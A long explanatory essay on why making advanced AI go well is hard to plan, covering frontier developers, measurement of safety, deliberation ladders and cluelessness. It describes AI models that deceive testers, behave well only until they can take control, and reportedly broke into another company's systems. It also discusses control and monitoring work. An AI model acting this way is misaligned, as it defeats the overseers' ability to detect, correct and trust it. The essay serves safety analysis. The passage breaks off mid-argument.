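# Why making advanced AI go well is hard to plan, and how bias arises in the organisations that build it

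## What does it mean for advanced AI to go well, and who is trying to bring it about?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as skilled people. Many researchers use an older name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for much the same thing. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is a stronger notion, and *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses the word for general AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities and could transform many sectors much faster than technology does today.

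The AI transition is the period in which people build advanced AI and it spreads through society. It differs from the arrival of most technologies because AI research is intellectual work. Once machines can do that work, early systems may help build better ones, which may help build still better ones. Bostrom and colleagues follow earlier writers in calling this feedback an intelligence explosion. They picture cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, and an economy whose growth rate plausibly rises by several orders of magnitude. They call this prospect speculative and assume it for the sake of analysis, without arguing that it is likely.

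### What would count as a good outcome

Alignment means getting an AI model to pursue the aims people intend for it. It is the best-known part of the problem, but it doesn't settle what those aims should be.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the overall goal as a future with wide appeal, in which humanity fulfils its potential and gives due weight to every kind of being whose interests are at stake. They admit that this is vague. They ask how the special circumstances of the transition to advanced AI should shift people's views, wherever those people start, rather than defending one moral theory. For example, a socialist and a libertarian give economic equality very different weight today, but the prospect of machines replacing nearly all labour might give both of them reason to care about it more. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical picture in which every point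 has an arrow. The approach is useful only where the arrows point in similar directions. The three authors concede that if people of each ideology drew a different lesson from advanced AI, the method would be no better than a lookup table.

People who want the transition to advanced AI to go well mostly agree on avoiding human extinction, but they agree less on how fast to proceed. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish between wanting life to eventually reach its full potential and wanting this to happen soon enough for people now alive to share in it. Someone who hopes that AI will lead to medicine that saves their own life has a reason to hurry, while someone who cares mainly about later generations loses less by waiting for safer methods.

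People disagree even more about the distant future. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an online essay, starts from the "value lock-in" hypothesis, on which the values built into the first superintelligent systems decide the long-run future. If those values were cautious and led to a world where everyone stayed on Earth and lived about as well as the very rich do today, humanity would have avoided extinction. Plenty of people would be delighted with that world, but a total utilitarian, who judges a future by its sum of wellbeing, would call it almost worthless compared with one in which flourishing beings spread far beyond Earth. The essay concludes that a cheap, reliable way to aim an AI at a chosen objective would make the worst cases unlikely but would still fall far short of securing the best ones. That conclusion depends on the lock-in hypothesis and a particular moral theory, but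 the weaker claim that obedient machines don't guarantee a good future doesn't depend on either.

### How the transition could go badly

The main dangers are these:

- Loss of control: AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them, with human extinction as the extreme case.
- Misuse: a person, group or state uses AI to do deliberate harm, for instance by designing a weapon of mass killing that is cheap and easy to build.
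- Concentration of power: a few people who control the most capable systems come to rule without needing anyone else's labour or consent.
- War: states fight over the lead in AI, or because they fear what a rival will do with it.
- A poor long-term outcome despite obedient machines: AI does what its controllers ask, and what they ask for squanders most of what the future could have held.

A defence against one of these can make another more likely. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a "doomsday device" that someone invents with the help of advanced AI and that almost anybody could then make. Stopping it might require extreme forms of surveillance and global agreement. They raise the option of favouring a path on which a single actor gains a decisive advantage and, if necessary, uses it to stabilise the world. That might prevent the misuse, but it would also create the kind of concentrated power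 that OpenAI promises in its charter to avoid enabling.

Choices of this kind are the subject of macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale actions taken now will improve the long-term future. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* divides AI macrostrategy into two kinds of work. Some people estimate single quantities, such as when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, and how hard alignment is. Others try to combine these estimates into a model that can guide action. Combining them matters because the quantities interact. For example, a research programme that needs fifteen years is unlikely to help if advanced AI is ten years away. The writer guessed that hundreds of people worked on alignment, but fewer than twenty worked mainly on models that combine the estimates.

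The estimates are uncertain. When a commenter asked how fast the change would be, the same writer first estimated that it would take a year or two to go from fairly ordinary systems to AI (or whoever controls it) running the world. The writer later replaced that estimate with a median of about three and a half years and a 90% range from six months to fifteen years. A government could pass laws and build institutions in fifteen years, but it could do very little in six months.

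### Who is building it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. As of December 2026, the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

Anthropic had around 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*), up from fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024 (IANS, 2026, *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires*). That is a small staff for its revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported yearly revenue of $6.6 million per employee, a little below the chipmaker Nvidia's $7.2 million, and nearly 2,000 customers who each pay at least $1 million a year.

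The company has also promised to buy computing capacity. An investor whom Fried quotes put the commitments at $637 billion, while the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes minimum payments for years whether or not it uses the capacity, but many of its customers pay by use and have made no long-term commitment.

OpenAI is similar in scale. Tetley (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report in March that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published in February, announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money.

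Google DeepMind is a unit of Google that combines two older laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. The three leading developers are rivals, but their businesses are connected. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Fried notes that those companies are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors.

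All three leaders say their purpose is to benefit humanity. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. Google DeepMind states its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" on its web page *Finding humour in AI*.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance a stated public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) published the 2021 wording, in which the purpose was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

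These statements are nearly interchangeable and rule out very little. A company could cite any of them to justify releasing a model next week or holding it back for a year. The most specific promise is in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names no outside judge of whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to qualify.

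Anthropic relies more on its corporate structure. Trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other stockholder matters. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves the founders largely in charge, because they and the employees can together overrule the trustees.

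The leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

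### Noise and bias

The people who build advanced AI systems know the most about them, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust what those people say.

Suppose someone who weighs exactly 70 kilos steps on ten bathroom scales. One shows 68, another 71.5, another 69, and the errors fall on both sides of the true weight. Scattered errors like these are called noise. If the same person tries ten other scales and every one shows 68, the errors all lean the same way, which is called bias.

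Averaging deals with the first problem and does nothing for the second. Write each reading as

reading = true weight + *b* + *e*

where *b* is the lean that all the scales share and *e* is a random error, different for each scale and zero on average. If a typical random error has size *s*, and the scales err independently, then the average of *n* readings has a typical random error of *s*/√*n*. With *s* at 1.5 kilos, ten scales bring it down to about half a kilo, and a hundred bring it down to 0.15. The shared lean *b* stays where it was. A thousand scales that all read two kilos low will give an average that is two kilos low.

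The biased scales also look more reliable, because their readings all match while the other set's readings differ. A person who doesn't know their own weight will naturally trust the biased set. You can't detect the fault from the readings alone. You have to put a known weight on the scales or compare them with a scale from a different maker.

Human judgement works in a similar way. If a thousand people estimate the chance that the AI transition ends in catastrophe, and their mistakes are unrelated, their average will be more accurate than most of the individual estimates. If they all work for companies whose value depends on the answer, or learned the subject from the same few teachers, their errors may be in the same direction, and averaging them helps much less. The same applies to critics who have built careers and friendships on warning about AI. None of these people need be dishonest,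 and having a stake in an answer doesn't show that the answer is wrong. It is a reason to look for an outside check, but good checks are scarce for the AI transition because nobody has been through such a transition before.

Two questions therefore have to be considered together: how anyone can plan the AI transition when its aims are disputed and the basic quantities are so uncertain, and whether the planners can judge how good their plans are.

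## Why is making AI go well a different problem from building it?

Engineers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of a text billions of times and adjusting it slightly to reduce its errors. A number called the loss measures how far off the predictions are. If a new training method lowers the loss, it probably works, and engineers often find out within hours or days. They can test an idea on many small models before they pay for a large one, and a failed idea usually wastes only computing time.

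Nobody has a loss for the AI transition. The two problems differ in at least five ways:

| | Building advanced AI | Making the transition go well |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Loss, test scores, revenue | No agreed measure |
| Feedback | Hours to months | Years or decades, and sometimes too late to act on |
| Repeatable trials | Many runs, and engineers discard the failures | One transition, with nothing to compare it to |
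| Control over the outcome | A developer picks its own data, methods and hardware | Rivals, governments, users and perhaps the AI systems themselves all affect the result |
| Agreement on the aim | Nearly everyone involved wants a more capable model | People disagree about speed, power and the distant future |

The contrast is a little less sharp than this, because builders can be misled by their own test scores. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that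 doctors were already treating.

Even so, somebody could count the missed cases afterwards, and a hospital can stop using a tool. Some failures of the AI transition would be permanent. After human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, and a small group with secure control of the most capable systems would have little reason to let others try again.

### Why a good test result can mislead

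Car makers crash cars into walls to test them, and the results predict fairly well what will happen on the road. If the tests miss a fault, the worst result is usually a few accidents and a recall. Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were like this, but his essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why it isn't. He discloses in the essay that his wife is Anthropic's president.

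He names one of them the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed clean while the authorities caught many of his rivals doping. Investigators later concluded that Armstrong had doped throughout his career and had hidden it unusually well. Suppose researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often. The model may have become more honest, or better at deceiving, or better at telling when someone would catch it. What the researchers see is

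observed deception = true deception × chance of catching it

Say a model deceives in 20% of tests and the researchers catch half of those cases, so they see deception in 10% of tests. After the new training they see it in 2%. The true rate may have dropped to 4%, with the researchers still catching half. Or the true rate may still be 20%, and the chance of catching it may have dropped from 50% to 10%. The test results are the same in both cases, but the model is much more dangerous in the second.

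Karnofsky mentions two lines of work that might help. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Others design stricter supervision, such as random audits in which extra effort goes into catching deception. Both address the second number in the equation, which ordinary testing does not measure.

The King Lear problem is named after Shakespeare's king. Two of his daughters flatter him while he has a kingdom to give away, then turn on him once he has divided it between them. During testing, people can modify a model or shut it down. If AI systems later run much of the economy, they may get chances to take control for good, and a model that can tell the two situations apart may behave differently in them. Nobody can run a clean test of the second situation, because a fully realistic test would mean handing over the power.

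Karnofsky's third worry, the lab mice problem, is the most out of date. When he wrote, AI systems were too weak to show the behaviour he feared, so experimenting on them was like studying human medicine using only mice. He expected this to be temporary, and much of it has passed. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who think catastrophic misalignment is speculative, accept that leading models have already shown some deception. But Karnofsky also feared that by the time researchers had realistic systems to study, companies would be copying and improving them too fast for the research to keep up.

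The fourth is the "first contact" problem. If AI becomes far more capable than people, methods that worked on human-like systems might fail without anyone noticing. Karnofsky compares preparing for this to preparing to meet extraterrestrials, and he doesn't claim to know how likely it is. This is the weakest of the four arguments because it rests mostly on what we don't know, but not knowing is also a reason to avoid doing something irreversible.

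### Which problems hold back a release?

A company can only hold back a model over a danger it recognises. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release a model, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. Dai's examples include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons and one that says it wants humanity to go extinct. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may well go ahead with a release before it is solved.

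Dai argues that solving a legible problem can do harm, because it removes the obstacle that was holding back the release. Some made-up numbers show how. Suppose a model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe from a legible problem and a separate, independent 10% risk from an illegible one. The total risk from releasing it is

1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19%

The company sees only the legible 10%. Its rule is to release a model when the visible risk is at most 2%, so it keeps this one back, and for now the world bears no risk from its release. Then the safety team does good work and cuts the legible risk to 2%. The company releases the model, and the total risk is

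1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8%

The model is safer than before, and the world is in more danger.

Suppose the team had instead made the illegible problem visible, without solving either problem. The company would see the full 19% risk and hold the model back. If the team then fixed the original legible problem, the company would see 11.8% and still hold it back. It would release the model only once the two risks together had fallen to 2%. This is why Dai ranks making problems legible above solving them. For the same reason, Dai thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, relies too heavily on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, because if someone solved that problem, the public would see no remaining reason to wait.

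The result changes if a rival would release the same unfixed model anyway, because the world then faces a 19% risk without the safety work. The work lowers that risk to 11.8% if the rival adopts the fix or the fixed model replaces the rival's. If the rival's release is uncertain, the work lowers the expected risk when the chance of that release is above 0.118/0.19, or about 62%. (If the rival releases its unfixed model regardless and the first company adds a fixed one, the world faces the risks from both.) Whether the same safety work helps or harms can therefore depend on a guess about competitors.

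The company's tolerance for risk matters too. If it accepted a visible risk of 15%, it would have released the model with both problems in it, and fixing the legible one would simply reduce the risk. Several people who commented on Dai's post doubted that leaders stop for problems they can see. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do hold back releases. At least sometimes, problems do hold them back. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

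A real company would also struggle to apply a 2% rule. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has sound probabilities for AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

Dai also considers an objection from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The objection is that solving obscure problems can require solving more visible ones first, so work on today's models may build skills researchers will need later. Dai would respond by asking whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter went further, saying that training on human feedback had made the hidden problems worse.

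The larger difficulty is that illegible problems are hard to identify. To outsiders, an important problem that few people understand looks much like an unimportant one that most people rightly ignore. Dai's original post gave no examples because Dai expected most readers to dismiss them. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a follow-up, lists some, including that AI systems may be too poor at philosophy to avoid catastrophic philosophical errors, and that people tend to neglect risks while trying to do good. Dai has spent years on illegible problems, so the ranking also favours Dai's own work.

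### Release, observe and repair

Some builders think the two problems are much closer than this. OpenAI uses iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, observing how it fails in use, and fixing both that model and its successors. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would jump from toy problems to changing the world. With that view, it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system".

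If that is right, releasing a model is one way to find its problems. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. The developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Users found the fault after testing had missed it, and the consequences were small.

The method still needs a rule for when to wait. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's statement when it came out, saying that it tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, anyone who wants to wait has to prove the danger, and each of Karnofsky's four problems is a reason they might not be able to.

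Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on care before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. On this view, making AI go well largely means building it well, though he also sees a role for governments and now wants the industry to slow down.

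The odds that AI goes well surely depend on what builders do. But a builder also needs to know whether it has been careful enough, and Karnofsky thinks that is very hard to measure. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. It would first have to notice that it couldn't, and its staff have a large financial stake in believing that it can.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on the builders. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and safety rules slow adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm. A system would have to handle minor decisions well before anyone trusted it with important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would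 shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything important to do.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. It opposes policies that mainly restrict who can have powerful AI, and it favours putting the main defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it. The paper sorts its proposals partly by what would happen if its view of AI is wrong. Early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help in any case. Competition and open model releases would help if AI is a normal technology, but the paper concedes that they might make a superintelligent system harder to control. It recommends pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change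 course.

### Failures that grow with capability

Changing course is possible only if the early failures are survivable. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that the company's luck with such failures would not last. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay at length. He wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale grows as the systems become more capable. He cited OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other rogue activity that OpenAI was still discovering.

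His argument can be written as a product, in which the expected harm from a release is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the damage it would do. Repairs lower the chance, but greater capability raises the damage. If each round of repairs cuts the chance by a third while the damage doubles, expected harm rises by a third with every release, and after ten rounds it is about 18 times what it was. To keep expected harm constant, the company would have to halve the chance each time. Failures that end the series are worse, because nobody can apply their lessons to a later release. If each release has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one in fifty releases is about 40%.

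Nobody knows the real rates. Robinson cites a small number of incidents, which show that failures recur but are too few to show how fast they are growing. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said he alone decided to speak.

The incidents do count against one part of the case for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so they find slow adoption reassuring. But the failure Robinson pointed to happened during testing, as Constantin reported, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented it. A commenter on Dai's post had already warned in general terms that a catastrophe could begin in testing or even training.

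Robinson wants AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human error can't lead to disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. A Chinese report on the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives a second proposal: before companies build markedly stronger systems, they should develop the science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, which would amount to solving the King Lear problem.

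The comparison with other industries has limits. People in aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know from accidents, so these industries are partly examples of trial and error too. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to nuclear power, but they do so to reassure readers. Nuclear accidents did mostly local harm, public backlash held the industry back in many countries, and states never raced to build reactors as they raced to build weapons. AI agents that can break into computers anywhere in the world don't fit that pattern well.

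OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes protections for each stage of a model's development and use: contained environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use it, and further safeguards once the public does. Adding protections before release, rather than only fixing problems afterwards, makes sense only if some failures are too serious to wait for.

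### What each approach can catch

Trial and error suits failures that people notice, survive and can trace to a cause, such as a chatbot misbehaving in long conversations. Robinson's argument is no reason to stop fixing such failures as they turn up. Trial and error works less well for harms that build up slowly from many sources. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that research on the harms of social media remains contested because it is so hard to attribute a harm to a product, whereas attribution is fairly easy after a transport accident.

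Amodei's argument applies best to accidents with a company's own models and to misuse of them, provided the company's tests can be trusted. It applies less well to a careless rival, unless that rival copies the careful company or the law forces it to. Resilience protects better against careless rivals, since a filter or a secure computer network works no matter who built the attacking system. Resilience also addresses concentration of power more directly, because even a very careful company can end up with too much power.

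An AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and defenders have advantages. They can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add protections outside the model. Karnofsky also thinks methods like these might work, but he doubts that people could tell whether they had. Even perfect detection would not help if obedient machines carried out badly chosen aims, because there would be no deception to find.

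## How can anyone plan when an action may help or harm?

A crucial consideration, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is an argument or fact that would overturn a plan, not merely adjust it. He introduced the idea in a talk at Oxford, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), with the example of a hiker who has a map and compass. The hiker plans in the ordinary way, through small corrections, working out how much water to carry and adjusting the heading by a degree or two. Then the hiker sees that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the earlier corrections were worthless.

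He also gives a more exact definition for people who have a fixed measure of how good an outcome is. Such a person pursues a large subgoal, such as more funding for a field of research, because they think it serves their final aim. A crucial consideration radically changes the subgoal's expected value, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Sometimes the expected value changes from positive to negative, and the person should then work against the subgoal.

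### Arguments that keep reversing

Crucial considerations can come in a series, each reversing the one before, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. One of his examples is whether to vote. Voting could help the better candidate win. But one vote almost never decides an election, so the time would be better spent on something more useful. However, the result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it makes voting worthwhile. Yet if the election is close enough for your vote to matter, about half the voters disagree with you, so either the candidates are about equally good or voters are poor judges, which weakens the case for voting again. Bostrom reached ten steps, with nine changes of mind, and said he stopped only because he had run out of energy.

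His more serious example is whether to support extra funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because somebody could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it sooner or later, and it would be worse if irresponsible people did so.
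4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead, and arriving sooner would leave them less time to prepare.
5. Push as hard as possible, because nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early, from a lower base, takes longer to finish.
6. Oppose funding, because superintelligence might remove the danger from nanotechnology if it came first, while nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer.
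7. Don't oppose it, because a small group can't change national funding much, and the scientists it antagonised would stop listening to its advice on safeguards.

Bostrom thinks ladders like these turn up most often when people try to do the most good on the largest scale. Billions of people have tried to live long and happy lives and have learned from one another what works, but nobody has had similar feedback on improving the next million years. He also suggests that the goal is hard to understand, that people alive now may be unusually close to a turning point in history, and that philosophers have only recently found some of the tools for discovering such arguments.

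### An example from AI safety

Suppose researchers at an AI company have developed a technique that makes models safer, and they are deciding whether to publish it. They think of three ways publishing could affect the risk of catastrophe, measured in percentage points. The figures are made up.

| Consideration | Effect on risk | Net benefit so far |
|---|---|---|
| The technique makes models safer | 1 point lower | +1 |
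| Safer models are easier to sell, which speeds up the race between developers | 1.5 points higher | −0.5 |
| Advanced AI arrives earlier, when there is less spare computing power for a sudden jump | 0.8 points lower | +0.3 |

The last row needs explanation. If chips pile up for years before anyone works out how to build advanced AI, whoever builds it first can run it on an enormous scale straight away, and everyone else gets little warning. If the discovery comes while chips are scarce, AI abilities will probably grow more gradually.

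The researchers should publish, then hold back, then publish. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* describes a similar conflict over whether to help the developers with the best values move faster. Helping them makes good values more likely to shape the first superintelligent systems, but it also intensifies the race and leaves less time to solve alignment.

More steps may follow the third. Small errors in the figures could also turn the net benefit into a net harm. If each of the three figures could be wrong by half a point, the net benefit could be anywhere from −1.2 to +1.8.

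A researcher who hopes to publish may stop thinking after the first row. If a colleague points out the second row, the researcher has a reason to keep thinking, but may feel free to stop again on finding the third. Someone who would rather keep the technique secret is more likely to stop at the second. This is a form of motivated reasoning, and it can affect even people who weigh each argument fairly.

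A toy model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose nine considerations bear on a decision, and each is equally likely to count one point for it or one point against. A person who always weighs all nine will decide in favour half the time. A second person, who weighs them one by one and stops as soon as the total is positive, will decide in favour about 75% of the time. In about a quarter of all cases, the second person goes ahead even though all nine together would have come out against it. Checking their arguments won't reveal the fault, because each one may be correct.

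Chess programmers have dealt with a similar problem. A program that stops calculating just after its queen takes a pawn will rate the position as a pawn better, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Programmers make the program continue until no important captures are pending, a method called quiescence search. The slides for Bostrom's talk mention it among the remedies for deliberation ladders. People have no such clear sign that the next step in an argument won't change the conclusion. But they can decide in advance how long to search, and they can ask someone who hopes for the opposite answer to look for the next step.

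### Bostrom's partial remedies

A chess program also has to judge positions when the game may be far from over. It scores them by simple features, such as how many pieces each side has and how safe the kings are. Bostrom suggests a similar shortcut for doing good, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent failure to achieve most of what the future could have held.

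It is still hard to tell whether a particular action serves that aim, so he proposes signposts, things people can easily recognise and have good reason to want more or less of. In 2014 he tentatively favoured international cooperation, faster progress on controlling AI, slower progress in computer hardware, and a long lead for whichever AI project was in front. He put a question mark beside economic growth. He imagined an administrator in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list to save everyone time. If the main long-run effect is to speed up AI research slightly, the administrator may have made the world worse in expectation.

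Bostrom suggests six things for people who suspect that they are still missing crucial considerations. They should avoid hasty action, especially if nobody could undo it, and do more analysis. When a striking new argument appears, they should change their estimates by less than it seems to justify, because another may follow. They should give each moral theory influence in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true, as if the theories had delegates in a parliament. While their conclusions about distant goals keep reversing, they can put more weight on nearer ones. They can also help civilisation become better at deliberating.

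Shrinking all the estimates by the same proportion doesn't change which option comes out ahead, but it makes the calculation matter less compared with other considerations, such as a promise to share safety work or the cost of publishing it. If the researchers halve every figure in the example, publishing still comes out ahead, but by 0.15 points instead of 0.3.

On nearer goals, Bostrom says that someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic might follow the selfish part until their altruistic reasoning reaches a stable conclusion. That would be harmless for most people, but an employee whose wealth depends on an AI company's growth could use the same advice to justify carrying on, and would have less reason to want to reach a conclusion.

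### Cluelessness

Bostrom's ladders consist of arguments that somebody can state. But an action will have effects over the next thousand years, and nobody will ever trace most of them to it. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no adequate grounds for judging whether an action's total long-run effect is good or bad.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a simple form of the problem from a complex one. An example of the simple form is helping an old woman across the road, which delays you, her and several strangers by a few seconds. If one of you conceives a child that day, the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. You have then helped to cause everything that child and its descendants do.

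These effects don't fade or cancel out. If there are *n* independent effects, each of size *v* and equally likely to be good or bad, their total will typically be about *v*√*n* in size, so a million effects will typically total about a thousand times the size of one. The distant effects almost certainly outweigh the benefit to the woman, and you have no idea whether their total is good or bad.

Greaves argues that this needn't affect the decision. Helping the woman could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so could not helping her, and neither possibility is more plausible. The unforeseeable effects therefore contribute nothing to the expected value, and you can choose based on the effects you can foresee.

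Her argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives two possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than the other. The philosopher James Lenman objects that the principle is false. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and that its cover has a single colour. If the possibilities are red and not red, the principle gives red a probability of one half. If they are red, blue, green and yellow, it gives red a probability of one quarter. Greaves replies that such contradictions show only that the principle can't be applied without limits, and that some uses of it may still be sound. Doctors rely on some version of it when they work out probabilities from a medical trial.

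In the complex form, there are particular reasons to think one action has the better long-run effects, different reasons to think the other does, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving a child's life also affects the size of the population, for decades and perhaps much longer. Some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few. Their arguments are of different kinds, so giving each side a probability of one half would be arbitrary. The AI researchers deciding whether to publish face the same difficulty, because they can't find an equal and opposite argument to cancel the effect on the race.

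One way to describe such uncertainty is with a range of probabilities. Suppose an action will be worth +2 if it succeeds and −3 if it fails, and the evidence is compatible with any probability of success from 50% to 70%. The expected value is then somewhere between −0.5 and +0.5, and the evidence doesn't favour any figure in that range over the others. Greaves considers several rules for choosing in this situation. She thinks the one that best captures people's discomfort leaves it indeterminate whether the action is permissible.

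Greaves is unsure how much this matters, because the same pattern appears when people decide whether to have children or give up caffeine, and most people make such decisions without much distress. Someone who was paralysed by all of them might be ill. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

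### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people are uncertain about the possibilities they know of and also unaware of many more. Some of these have never occurred to anyone, while others are known only under a broad heading. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

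The possibilities people know about are also a biased sample. People who like to act may think of more reasons for acting, while cautious people may think of more ways for a project to go wrong. Finding a new objection should change people's view of what else they have missed, but it's unclear by how much.

DiGiovanni says that a plan has to pass two tests. The first is whether its target is good, such as whether a future shaped by humans would really be better than one shaped by AI systems, given how many versions of each there could be. The second is whether the plan will move the world towards that target without doing worse harm elsewhere. He applies these tests to AI control, which tries to stop AI models from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He estimates that work on AI control could lower the probability of a future ruled by rogue AI by as much as two percentage points, or raise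 it by as much as one. It could rise if control methods made companies complacent, for instance. DiGiovanni admits that he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", but he argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

He has since set out the argument as three premises in a 2026 summary, *Cluelessness*:

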